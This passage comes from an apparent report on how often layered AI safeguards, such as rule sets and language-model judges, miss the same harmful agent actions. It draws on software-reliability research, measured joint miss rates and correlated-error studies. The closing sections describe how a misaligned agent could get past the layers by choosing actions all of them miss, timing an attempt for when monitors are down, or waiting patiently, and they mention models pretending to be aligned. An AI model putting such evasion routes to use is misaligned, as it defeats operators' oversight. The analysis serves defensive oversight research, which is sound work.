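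Stand-alone tests can also lead engineers to choose the wrong improvement. Suppose they could either eliminate the second layer's misses on ordinary actions or cut its miss rate on hard ones from 82% to 64%. Either change would lower the layer's stand-alone miss rate from 10% to 8.2%. Eliminating the misses on ordinary actions would leave the joint miss rate at 6.7%, while the improvement on hard actions would lower it to 5.3%.

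### Separate teams, shared failures

The hard tenth is a small example of a result about software. Some engineers hoped to make software very reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each answer. The case for this depended on the versions failing independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, derived the conditions for this independence.

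Imagine all the programs that programmers might write to one specification. Each possible input *x* has a difficulty θ(*x*), the share of those programs that fail on it. If two programs are picked at random, separately, the chance that both fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance measures how much the difficulty differs between inputs, and it can't be negative. In the example, θ is 0.82 for a tenth of the actions and 0.02 for the rest, so its average is 0.1 and its variance is 0.0576. The formula gives 0.01 + 0.0576 = 0.0676, which rounds to the 6.8% found above.

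Two randomly chosen programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. Keeping the teams apart doesn't change this, since the formula already assumes that the teams had no influence on each other. A low failure rate doesn't make independence more likely either. Eckhardt and Lee calculated the effect for programs that fail on an average of 2 in 10,000 inputs. In their example, no program fails on about 99% of inputs, and up to a tenth of programs fail on each of the others. A majority vote would need 17 programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, compared with five if the programs failed independently.

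Voting can even increase the share of hard actions that get through. If the three layers in the example blocked an action only when at least two of them objected, they would miss 91% of the hard actions, compared with 82% for one layer alone. Overall they would miss 9.3%, only slightly less than a single layer's 10%. An operator who wants redundancy to reduce misses should therefore let any one layer block an action, although this also blocks more harmless ones.

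Eckhardt and Lee's formula describes an average over possible pairs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini stress in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that a particular pair may do much better or worse than that average, so the formula can't replace measuring the pair an operator has.

### Layers that find different things hard

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to versions developed by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, so an input that is hard for one may be easy for the other. The covariance of the two functions replaces the variance, and unlike a variance it can be negative. In theory, when it is negative, two versions fail together less often than the product of their failure rates predicts.

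If each layer still misses 82% of a hard tenth of actions and 2% of the rest, but the two hard tenths have no actions in common, the joint miss rate falls to 0.36%, about a third of the 1% that multiplication predicts. If half of the actions that are hard for one layer are also hard for the other, the joint miss rate is 3.6%. If a tenth are, it is exactly 1%, because an action that is hard for one layer is then no more likely than any other action to be hard for the second.

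Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Even with a positive covariance, layers that differ somewhat should do better on average than equally reliable layers that are likely to fail on exactly the same things.

A different kind of layer can be worth having even if it is less accurate. In the original example, adding a second layer with a 10% miss rate left a joint miss rate of 6.8%. A layer that missed 30% of harmful actions, independently of the first, would bring it down to 3%. Any independent layer that missed less than 68% would be a better addition than the original second layer. But Littlewood and colleagues point out that a method very different from the first may be so unreliable that the pair ends up worse.

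Diversity has other drawbacks. Airbus used diverse software in the flight controls of its A320 family. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and systems engineers, and that communication is an important defence against errors in the requirements.

A simpler way to get some diversity is to give identical copies slightly different inputs. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The second copy kept running through 82% of software failures, because many of them occurred only in a particular state that the two copies did not share. An operator could try something similar by showing a monitor the same action in two formats. This would help to the extent that the monitor's mistakes came from the format rather than the action itself.

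In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) applies the covariance formula to one AI model that writes code and another that checks it. If the two learned from much the same data, the checker may tend to overlook the errors that the writer tends to make. Ghanem would test this by dividing the checker's miss rate on the writer's errors by its miss rate on errors from another source. A ratio of 1 would mean that multiplying the failure rates is safe. The ratio in the hard-tenth example is 6.8.

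### Twenty-seven programs

In 1986 Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before entering the experiment, and each got a different set of tests so that no single set could remove the same faults from all of them.

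They then ran the 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst gave a correct result in 99% of cases, but the failures tended to cluster on the same cases.

| Programs failing on the same case | Cases expected if failures were independent | Cases observed |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | about 127 | 1,255 |
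| Three or more | fewer than 1 | 704 |

The expected figures follow from the programs' individual failure rates. On two of the cases, eight programs failed at once.

One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from Irvine failed on all of those and 613 others. Their joint failure rate was therefore as high as it could be, whereas independence would predict less than one joint failure in the million cases. The worst program failed on 9,656 cases but shared only 36 of those failures with the Virginia program. In a system that needs only one correct program, the worst program would have been a much better partner for the Virginia program than the Irvine program was, despite failing ten times as often as the Irvine program.

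Some programmers had made the same mistake. For example, more than one tested whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring an angle, but forgot one of the two values that indicate a straight line. This caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, all 37 on inputs where the first program also failed. Other mistakes seemed unrelated. Knight and Leveson explain in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that programs could fail on the same input because of different faults in different parts of the code. So checking that two layers share no flaw is not enough to show that they fail independently.

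Knight and Leveson were replying mainly to Algirdas Avizienis, a proponent of the voting method, and several of his former students, who argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered that the critics had published no test of independence on their own programs. They added that a NASA experiment with 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics favoured, had also rejected independence. This is a good answer to the claim that careless work explained the result. But the programs in the 1986 experiment had at most about 1,000 lines and solved a single problem, so its tenfold excess can't be assumed to hold for other systems.

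Redundancy helped, but less than multiplying the failure rates would suggest. The average failure rate fell from 0.0007 for one program to 0.00004 for three programs voting, about 18 times lower. If failures had been independent, the rate for three would have been about 0.000001. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and found 429 coincident failures, where 115 would be expected if failures were independent.

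Knight and Leveson could reject independence because they had a million cases and the failures were common enough to count. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

### One cause, several failures

Layers can also fail together for reasons that have nothing to do with how hard a case is. If two monitors read the same activity log and the logging service stops, both will miss even the most obvious misconduct. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure and usually describe it with a number called the beta factor. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, defines it as the conditional probability that a common cause takes out the other channels too. In the simplest model, a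 share β of each layer's failures comes from a cause that disables both layers, and the rest are independent:

P(both fail) = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

If each layer fails 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures are shared, the joint rate is

0.1 × 0.01 + (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.0011

Multiplying the stand-alone rates gives 0.0001, but joint failures are about 11 times as frequent when the layers share a tenth of their failures. Over 90% of these joint failures come from the common cause. Adding a third identical layer would leave the joint rate at 0.001, a thousand times the one in a million expected if the layers failed independently. Halving the shared failures would nearly halve the joint rate. In this example, a second logging service would therefore reduce joint failures more than a third monitor would.

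Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Having three parts protects an aircraft against a random defect in any one of them, but not against a common cause that affects all three. Similarly, a single fragment can disable two engines on the same shotline.

The beta factor and the hard-tenth model can give the same joint miss rate for two layers but different rates for three. A beta factor of 0.66 reproduces the 6.8% joint miss rate from the hard-tenth example. For three layers, it predicts 6.7%, because a common cause defeats all of them, while the hard-tenth model predicts 5.5%, because a third layer still catches some hard cases. Measuring two layers together can't show which model is right, so an operator who adds a third has to test all three together.

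### A case where multiplication is safe

One kind of multiplication gives a safe answer even when failures are related. The Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software, and its builders had to show that it fails no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and so much simpler that it might plausibly have no design faults. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2011) proposes multiplying the primary system's failure rate by the probability that the secondary system is *imperfect*, meaning that it has a fault that could make it fail.

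If the probability that the simple system has a fault were 1% (an invented figure), the chance that both systems fail on a random demand would be at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. A difficult demand can't make a fault more likely, because whether the simple system has one was settled when its designers finished it. The bound assumes the worst case, in which a faulty simple system fails every time the primary system does.

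The same reasoning could apply to an AI monitor backed by a very simple permission rule, such as one that gives the agent no way to delete backups. If the monitor misses 5% of the harmful actions the agent attempts, and there is a 1% chance that the rule has any gap, the joint miss rate is at most 0.05%. The operator would need good evidence for the 1% figure, which would be hard to get for a rule with dozens of exceptions. The two estimates may also be wrong for the same reason. If a careless team built both layers, for example, both are probably worse than the operator believes.

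The 1% in these examples is the chance that the simple layer has a fault, not the chance that it fails on any given demand. A layer with no fault will never fail, but a faulty one may fail repeatedly, which matters a great deal over many tasks.

### When failures persist from task to task

The 95% chance of at least one loss in the four-step example assumed that tasks were independent, with a fresh 0.001 chance that the agent attempts harm in each one. But the 0.001 might instead reflect uncertainty about the model. Perhaps there is a 99.9% chance that it never attempts harm and a 0.1% chance that it attempts harm in every task. The other three probabilities multiply to 0.003, so a model that always attempts harm would cause about 3,000 losses in a million tasks.

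| Meaning of the 0.001 | Chance of any loss in a million tasks | Average number of losses, if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| Each task has a 0.1% chance of an attempt | 95% | 3.2 |
| The model has a 1% chance of being one that attempts harm in a tenth of its tasks | 1% | 300 |
| The model has a 0.1% chance of being one that attempts harm in every task | 0.1% | 3,000 |

The expected number of losses is 3 in every row, so neither it nor P_K distinguishes the rows. If a single loss would be a disaster, the last row is by far the safest. A company that could survive three outages but not 3,000 might prefer the first row.

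Persistence also makes it more useful to withdraw a model after its first loss. In the last row, a model that attempts harm in every task would cause its first loss after about 330 tasks on average. If staff noticed that loss and withdrew the model, expected losses would fall from 3 to about 0.001. In the first row, withdrawing the model would achieve little if its replacement had the same small chance of an attempt in each task. Withdrawal is also less effective when many copies run at once. With 10,000 copies of a model that always attempts harm, about 30 losses would occur in the first round of tasks.

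A clean record is informative in the last row as well. After 1,000 tasks without a loss, the chance that the model is of the harmful kind falls from 0.1% to about 0.005%. In the first row, the same record doesn't change the chance of a loss on the next task. The last row's calculation assumes, however, that a harmful model starts misbehaving immediately, and one that waited would have the same clean record.

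The layers' failures can also persist from one try to the next. The earlier calculation gave an agent a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries, assuming each try had an independent 5% chance. If the layers always respond the same way to the same action, repeating a blocked action gains the agent nothing, and its chance of success stays at 5%. But an action that gets through once will get through every time, so the agent can keep using it until somebody closes the gap.

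An operator usually has one set of layers, and its failure rate may be far from the average for systems of its kind. Littlewood and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which adding a second version of a program only halves the average failure rate, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000, but the rate that the builders can promise with 99% confidence improves tenfold, from one in 100 to one in 1,000. This could happen if good versions mostly share the same few faults, while bad versions each have different extra faults. The second version then adds little to a good first version but protects well against a bad one.

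## How often do AI safeguards fail on the same cases?

Yang tested the multiplication rule on five layers of the kind an operator might put around an AI agent. The test set held 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, of which 560 were labeled as ones a safeguard should block, 379 as ones it should allow and 180 as ones that call only for a warning. One layer was a set of 174 hand-written rules that match patterns in an action's text. The other four were judges, which are general-purpose language models that read the action and return a verdict: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. All five layers gave a verdict on every action, so Yang could count directly how many of the 560 actions that should be blocked got past two or more layers.

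Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have blocked. If they failed independently, both would miss the same action 1.1% of the time, but both missed 5.2% (29 actions). The rules alone missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the rules and Opus together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if they failed independently. An operator who already had Opus and could add only one more layer should therefore have chosen the rules over Haiku, even though Haiku was more accurate on its own.

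In the invented four-step example, with the probabilities of attempt, reach and loss unchanged, the two judges' actual joint miss rate gives a 96% chance of at least one loss in a million tasks. An operator who multiplied the judges' separate miss rates would expect a 49% chance. Replacing Haiku with the rules lowers the chance from 96% to 53%.

The miss rates above count a verdict of "review", which refers the action to a person, as a catch. Yang also reports a stricter count that treats it as a miss, because nobody has stopped the action yet. GPT-5.5 answered "review" for 47 of the 560 actions, so its miss rate is 1.4% on the lenient count and 9.8% on the strict one. Switching between the counts reversed five of the study's conclusions, and each time the lenient count favoured the judge that deferred most often. The right count depends on whether someone reads the referrals and decides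 well, and the study had no human reviewers. If an operator has nobody on duty at night, the strict count is the right one for those hours.

### How many layers is a stack worth?

To compare stacks whose layers differ in accuracy, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(geometric mean miss rate)

The geometric mean of two miss rates is the square root of their product, and ln is the natural logarithm. If *k* independent layers each miss a share *g* of harmful actions, together they miss *g*^*k*, and dividing the logarithms recovers *k*. For Haiku and Opus on the lenient count, the result is

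ln 0.0518 ÷ ln 0.1054 ≈ 1.32

so the two judges are worth about one and a third independent layers. The rules and Opus come to 2.06. A figure above 2 means that two layers missed the same action slightly less often than independence predicts, which can easily happen by chance.

Because the scale is logarithmic, the extra 0.32 of a layer only halves a single judge's misses, whereas a whole independent layer of the same accuracy would cut them more than ninefold. On this scale, two layers from the invented hard-tenth example count as 1.17 layers.

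The table gives results on the strict count. The expected numbers follow from the layers' stand-alone miss rates.

| Layers | Actions they all missed, of 560 | Expected if independent | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus and Sonnet | 53 | 12 | 1.22 |
| Haiku and Opus | 35 | 8 | 1.32 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 32 | 11 | 1.44 |
| All four judges | 19 | 0.2 | 1.65 |
| Rules and Haiku | 14 | 11 | 1.86 |
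| Rules and Opus | 7 | 8 | 2.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 2 | 0.02 | 2.77 |

Every pair of judges falls between 1.2 and 1.4, and the rules paired with any one judge fall between 1.9 and 2.1. The rules combined with any one judge missed fewer actions than all four judges together. The last row is based on only two joint misses, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 2.1 to 3.8.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. Each pairing of GPT-5.5 with a Claude model scored slightly higher than the pairings of Claude models with one another, but GPT-5.5's verdicts came from an older run with no record of the exact version or settings. Yang therefore added a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, and ran it on 431 of the 560 actions. DeepSeek came to between 1.26 and 1.34 layers when paired with each of the other four judges, and 1.83 when paired with the rules.

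Two layers can score well above 1 on this measure even if their failures overlap as much as possible. If one layer misses 50% of actions and the other misses 1%, and the worse layer also misses everything the better one misses, the pair still scores 1.74. Yang therefore reports this minimum score for each stack. The minimum is at most 1.17 for the pairs in the table, so it hardly affects the comparison, but it matters when one layer is much weaker than the other.

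### Better alone, no better in the stack

On the strict count, the rules alone missed 13.9% of actions and the average judge missed 13.3%, but adding the rules to a set of three judges helped much more than adding a fourth judge. There are four ways to choose three of the four judges. Across those four sets, the three judges together missed 98 actions, counting some more than once. The rules caught 86 of the 98, or 88%, about the same share as they caught of all 560 actions. The remaining judge caught 22, so its catch rate fell from 87% on all the actions to 22% on those the other three missed.

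Yang then added a supplementary pack of rules to the rule layer. The layer's stand-alone miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it still caught 86 of the 98 actions that three judges had missed. None of its new catches was among those 98. A stand-alone test counts every catch, but in a stack a catch helps only if the other layers would have let the action through. For the same reason, even a very inaccurate layer can help a little. A list of 50 patterns that missed 86% of the actions on its own still caught 9 of the 98.

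The supplementary pack also exposes a weakness in the equivalent-layers measure. Most of the newly caught actions came from one part of the test set, where the rules' scores with the four judges fell from 1.75–2.05 to 1.56–1.88. The scores fell even though the number of joint misses was unchanged, because the rules now had a lower miss rate and independence would have predicted fewer joint misses. An operator who ranked stacks by equivalent layers would have rejected a harmless improvement. The measure is useful for deciding what kind of layer to try next, but operators should compare assembled stacks by joint miss rate when choosing which to keep.

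### How far the result travels

On the strict count, the pooled data give fairly strong evidence that rules and judges overlap less in their failures than two judges do. The 95% intervals for the two kinds of pair do not overlap, running from 1.16 to 1.55 for the judge pairs and from 1.67 to 2.53 for the rule pairs. The evidence that rules and judges fail independently is much weaker. Yang tested whether the data could rule out a twofold departure from independence in either direction, measured by the odds of a joint miss, and found that they could not for any of the four rule pairs. For the rules and Haiku, the 90% interval ran from about half the odds expected under independence to 2.3 times those odds. Rules and judges could therefore still have a moderate tendency to fail together.

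All three collections of actions also came from Yang's own project. The developers had added rules whenever an action in the largest collection exposed a gap, which partly explains the rules' 6.1% miss rate there. On a collection covering subjects the default rules were not written for, the miss rate was 52.9%. Even if its failures were independent of the other layer's, a layer with that miss rate would let through about half of what the other layer missed.

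Yang also tested the layers on 558 risky pieces of code from another team's collection, all of which every judge had assessed. The rules missed 77% of them, and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. On a scale where 0 is the greatest possible overlap in misses and 1 is independence, the rules paired with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, down from 0.86 to 1.10 in the main study. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19, compared with 0.08 to 0.33. Adding the rules to a judge therefore still gave less overlap than adding a second judge, but multiplying the miss rates would have underestimated how often both missed. An operator should expect the rules and judges to be nearly independent only on the kind of actions the rules were written for.

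The amount of overlap was more stable than the accuracy of any one layer. When Yang ran the judges again under different conditions, Sonnet 4.6 raised false alarms on 76 of the 379 harmless actions, up from 6 in an earlier run recorded as the same version. The judge pairs were still equivalent to between 1.20 and 1.37 layers, and the rule pairs to between 1.88 and 2.18. A provider can also change the model version without warning. In the main run, the provider answered 50 of the 112 batches meant for Opus 5 with the older Opus 4.8, and for 36 of those the only sign of the switch was the version field in the log. An operator who doesn't record that field may be relying on a joint miss rate measured for a different stack.

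The study tested a fixed set of actions, and nobody was trying to beat the layers, so these rates are averages over that set. An agent that searched for actions that both layers miss could get past them much more often.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Studies of ordinary question-answering suggest that the overlap between judges is part of a wider pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On a set with up to ten options, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same basic design shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even across companies and designs. A model from Google and one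 from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

These percentages are calculated only from questions that both models got wrong and don't show how often that happens, so they can't be used as joint miss rates. If two monitors can only allow or block an action, they agree whenever both are wrong. Agreement on a particular wrong answer matters more when one model checks another's work, because a checker that makes the same mistake will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves for this reason. A monitor that verifies an agent's account of what it did could have the same problem.

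Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so a fair comparison has to remove that effect. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built on a measure that does so:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, that is 9 percentage points above chance out of a possible 18, so the similarity is 0.5. Both are then wrong on 5.5% of questions, instead of the 1% expected by chance. For questions with several options, Goel and colleagues refined the measure so that it counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability that a model gives each option.

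"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Models used as judges also gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after allowing for accuracy. The evidence covers only multiple-choice questions and shows an association without establishing its cause. The models are also well behind today's. But if the trend has continued, two newer judges may each miss less than the two they replace, while their remaining misses overlap more.

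A larger panel doesn't solve the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items in the main dataset was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli estimated the number of independent votes that the panel was worth as

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation)

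where *k* is the number of judges and the correlation is between their errors. It is 0 if two judges' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err on the same items. With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, the result is 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number of such judges would be worth only about 2.6. The majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% predicted for judges that erred independently. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence would predict fewer than one.

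Kohli's figure of 2.2 effective votes applies to averaged opinions, not to a stack of safeguards in which any one layer can block an action. In the hard-tenth example, the errors have a correlation of 0.64, so the number of effective votes could never exceed about 1.6. Yet 12 such layers, each able to block, match two independent ones, and further layers would continue to catch some of the hard actions. The panel result is a strong argument against letting similar monitors vote, but it is less useful for deciding how many to install if each has a veto.

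### Hard cases or shared habits?

Two judges may miss the same action because it is hard for anyone to recognize, or because they learned to make the same mistake in training. An operator might fix the second problem by adding a judge with different training, but that judge would probably still struggle with actions that are hard for anyone to recognize.

Yang tried to separate the effect of difficult cases from that of shared habits. For each pair of layers, the study scored an action's difficulty by how many of the other layers missed it. Difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the overlap in a pair's misses, depending on which layers were used to score it and how the study counted referrals. The lower figures came from including the rules, whose misses reveal little about what is hard for a language model. The remaining overlap doesn't prove that the layers share a habit, because a better measure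 of difficulty might explain more of it.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied a chatbot with seven safeguards. As a control, they ran the same automated attack three times against the chatbot with no safeguards, and its successes had an average correlation of 0.62 between runs. Pairs of safeguards, excluding one that blocked almost everything, had correlations between 0.49 and 0.65, so no pair clearly exceeded the control's average. Adjusting for how easily each request succeeded against the unprotected chatbot removed 71% of the correlation. Without the control, the correlations between safeguards would have looked like evidence of shared weaknesses.

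Kohli found that difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset, or 13.5% with a finer scale. This seems to contradict Yang, and Alotaibi and Ahmed, but they measured difficulty by how AI systems performed, whereas Kohli measured it by how much people disagreed about an item. Most language models may fail on an item that nearly everyone finds easy, and Kohli's method counts that as shared error, not difficulty. If monitors' shared misses are of this kind, a human reviewer could catch many of them, provided the reviewer sees some of the actions that the monitors approved.

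Operators could also remove some shared causes with little effort. Yang's judges all used the same prompt template and saw only the text of the action. The study didn't test this, but giving one judge a different prompt, or information such as what the agent did earlier in the task, might reduce the overlap more than switching companies did.

### One mistake in many programs

Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, and the shared failures could be traced to their causes. Five coding tools, running 23 models between them, wrote the missile-launch program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In the million-case trial, 27 of those 48 never failed, and most of the others failed on a few hundred cases each.

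Most faulty programs had the same geometrical error. Two launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs tested the circle that passes through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the tool or the language didn't reliably prevent this. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs from different tools, 87 failed on exactly the same cases, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool. Some rarer failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to compare angles. An operator who has several AI tools write rule layers from one security policy could get the same misreading in every layer.

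The agents' programs had 3.7 times as many joint failures as they would have had if they failed independently, while the students' programs had about ten times as many. The agents' ratio was lower because one very bad program failed on 10,469 cases, which greatly raised the number of joint failures expected by chance, so it doesn't mean that coding agents are more diverse than students. Among the Pascal programs alone, the ratio was 155.

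Letting three programs vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, which Ron and colleagues present as strong evidence for the method. But one bad program accounted for 56% of the individual programs' failures, and the other 47 averaged only 173. Voting works very well when only one program is wrong, but it does little when two of the three share an error. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 cases, about as many as a typical faulty program did alone.

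The overlap could be wider still if one family of models writes an operator's software, monitors it and tests it for weaknesses. Ghanem calls this a hypothesis, because nobody has measured shared failures across all three roles.

### Judgement and assumption in place of measurement

Developers also rely on layers of training to make models less likely to attempt harm, which lowers P_attempt in the four-step chain. It is much harder to measure whether these layers fail together, because the failure that matters might appear only in a future, more capable model. Dung and Mai (2025) used reasoning instead of measurement in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, judging which of seven failure modes apply to each of seven alignment techniques. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing.

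Three of the seven techniques take few extra resources to add to current training methods. One trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI, and the third has a weaker model supervise a stronger one. These three share five failure modes. For example, all three could fail if a model learns early in training to pretend to be aligned, or if judging an answer is not much easier than producing it. The second and third have exactly the same failure modes. Six of the seven techniques could fail if models generalize from their alignment training in dangerous ways.

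Dung and Mai consider debate and representation engineering the most promising affordable pair of techniques. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a judge. Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. The only failure mode their table lists for both is dangerous generalization. The table is not entirely reliable, though. It marks deception and collusion as no problem for iterated amplification, in which a person breaks a hard task into parts for weaker AIs, but they warn of both in the text.

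Such a table would also mark a shared failure mode the same way whether it makes two techniques fail together often or rarely. Suppose a condition has a 10% chance of arising and two techniques each have a 10% chance of failing overall. If each fails 82% of the time when the condition arises, the chance that both fail is 6.8%, as in the hard-tenth example. If each fails only 20% of the time when it arises, the chance is about 1.1%, close to the 1% expected if the failures were independent. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it leaves out monitoring and other controls on a model that is already misaligned. It is a reasonable guide to which combinations deserve testing, but it can't provide a joint miss rate.

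Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, estimated how often four layers of a proposed seven-layer defence for government chatbots would miss an attack that escalates gradually over a conversation. The estimates were 30%, 15%, 20% and 5%, which Patil multiplied to get a combined miss rate of 0.045%. The 5% is for human reviewers, on the grounds that they catch most flagged cases. But whether a conversation reaches a reviewer depends largely on the automated layers. If attacks that got past the other three layers never reached a reviewer, the combined miss rate would be 0.9%, 20 times higher, even if those three layers failed independently of each other.

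To allow for correlated failures, Patil used the formula

joint miss rate = (product of the miss rates)^(1 − ρ) × (worst layer's miss rate)^ρ

where ρ runs from 0 for independent layers to 1 for complete correlation. Patil describes this as a heuristic, and no measurement supports the values of ρ. The published results don't follow from it either. At a ρ of 0.5 the formula gives 1.2%, while Patil's table has 3.5%. At 0.7 the table has 8.2%, which is impossible if the reviewers really miss only 5% of all attempts, because no attempt gets through unless they miss it too.

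Yang's counts allow a rough check of the formula. On the strict count, a ρ of about 0.62 fits the six pairs of judges on average. With that value, the formula predicts that about 9 of the 560 actions would get past all four judges, but 19 did. So even with a correlation taken from real pairs, the formula underestimates the misses of the four-judge stack by about half.

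## What changes when the agent chooses when and where to act?

The joint miss rates that Yang and others measured are averages over actions that researchers collected in advance. An agent that wanted to cause harm would choose its own actions, and those that every layer misses would suit it best. This is the strongest objection to borrowing safety methods from fields such as nuclear engineering. An intelligent opponent can make otherwise unrelated failures happen together, for example by waiting to act until a backup is out of service, whereas a pump's failure isn't deliberately timed. If a misaligned agent can do this, a low correlation between layers in tests is a poor guide to how well they would contain it.

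### Making unrelated failures coincide

In the invented hard-tenth example, each of two layers misses 82% of the actions it finds hard and 2% of the rest. Suppose the two sets of hard actions overlap only by chance, so that 1% of all harmful actions are hard for both layers. The layers then fail independently, so their operator would measure a correlation of zero, and multiplying their average miss rates gives the correct average for the pair, 1%. But an agent that can recognize the actions that are hard for both layers, and takes only those, gets through 0.82 × 0.82, or 67%, of the time.

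An agent can also choose when to act. If two monitors are each out of service 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both are down for about 53 minutes a year. An agent that acted at a random time would have a one-in-10,000 chance of finding both down, but one that could see the monitors' status could wait until they were.

*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes a patient attacker who attacks only if that day's chance of success is at least *p*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance each day is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An attacker who strikes on the first day succeeds half the time. With *p* set at 0.9, the attacker waits ten days on average and succeeds 95% of the time. With *p* at 0.99, the average wait is 100 days and the success rate is 99.5%. The defences are identical in all three cases, so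 an attack's chance of success depends on the attacker's patience as well as the defences.

The arithmetic of the four-step chain for an agent still holds, because P_pass is by definition the share of the agent's *own* attempts that get past the layers. But tests spread evenly over the days would mismeasure P_pass, putting it at 50% for an agent whose real figure is 95%. A patient agent also makes fewer attempts, so an operator may be reassured by a low P_attempt even though it comes with a high P_pass.

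Estimates of correlation between safeguards also depend on the attacker. One of the safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested blocked 96% of attacks, and its measured correlation with every other safeguard was near zero because it failed too rarely for a comparison. A more capable attacker might beat it on exactly the cases that beat the others. On a second chatbot, which was better at refusing harmful requests, they again could not assess this safeguard properly, although they could still measure the other six. They conclude that this kind of analysis is informative about weak safeguards but not strong ones, and they offer no solution.

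### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts had much the same argument about terrorism in the years after 2001. Several American methods for deciding which sites to protect used the formula

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

where threat is the probability of an attack and vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected that the formula ignores correlations among its three factors and can't show how best to divide a protective budget. Cox also thought it a mistake to assign probabilities directly to an intelligent opponent's actions, instead of working out how the opponent would pursue its goals with the information it has. The four-step chain has a similar form, with P_attempt as the threat, so the objection applies to it as well.

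The Department of Homeland Security's 2006 assessment of biological weapons is a large-scale example of the problem. It ranked 28 pathogens by the deaths that terrorists might cause with them. Its model followed an attack through 17 stages and treated each decision by the terrorists, such as the choice of target, as a random event whose probability was estimated by experts. The department said the method was based on earlier work on nuclear reactor safety.

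*Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment of 2006*, a 2008 review by a National Research Council committee, pointed out that a discovery about how deadly a pathogen was would not have changed the modelled probability that terrorists would choose it. The committee wanted such probabilities to be "the outputs of analysis, not required input parameters". It also believed that any attack the authorities detected, even a failed one, would change every probability in the model, so analysts would have to estimate the key ones again.

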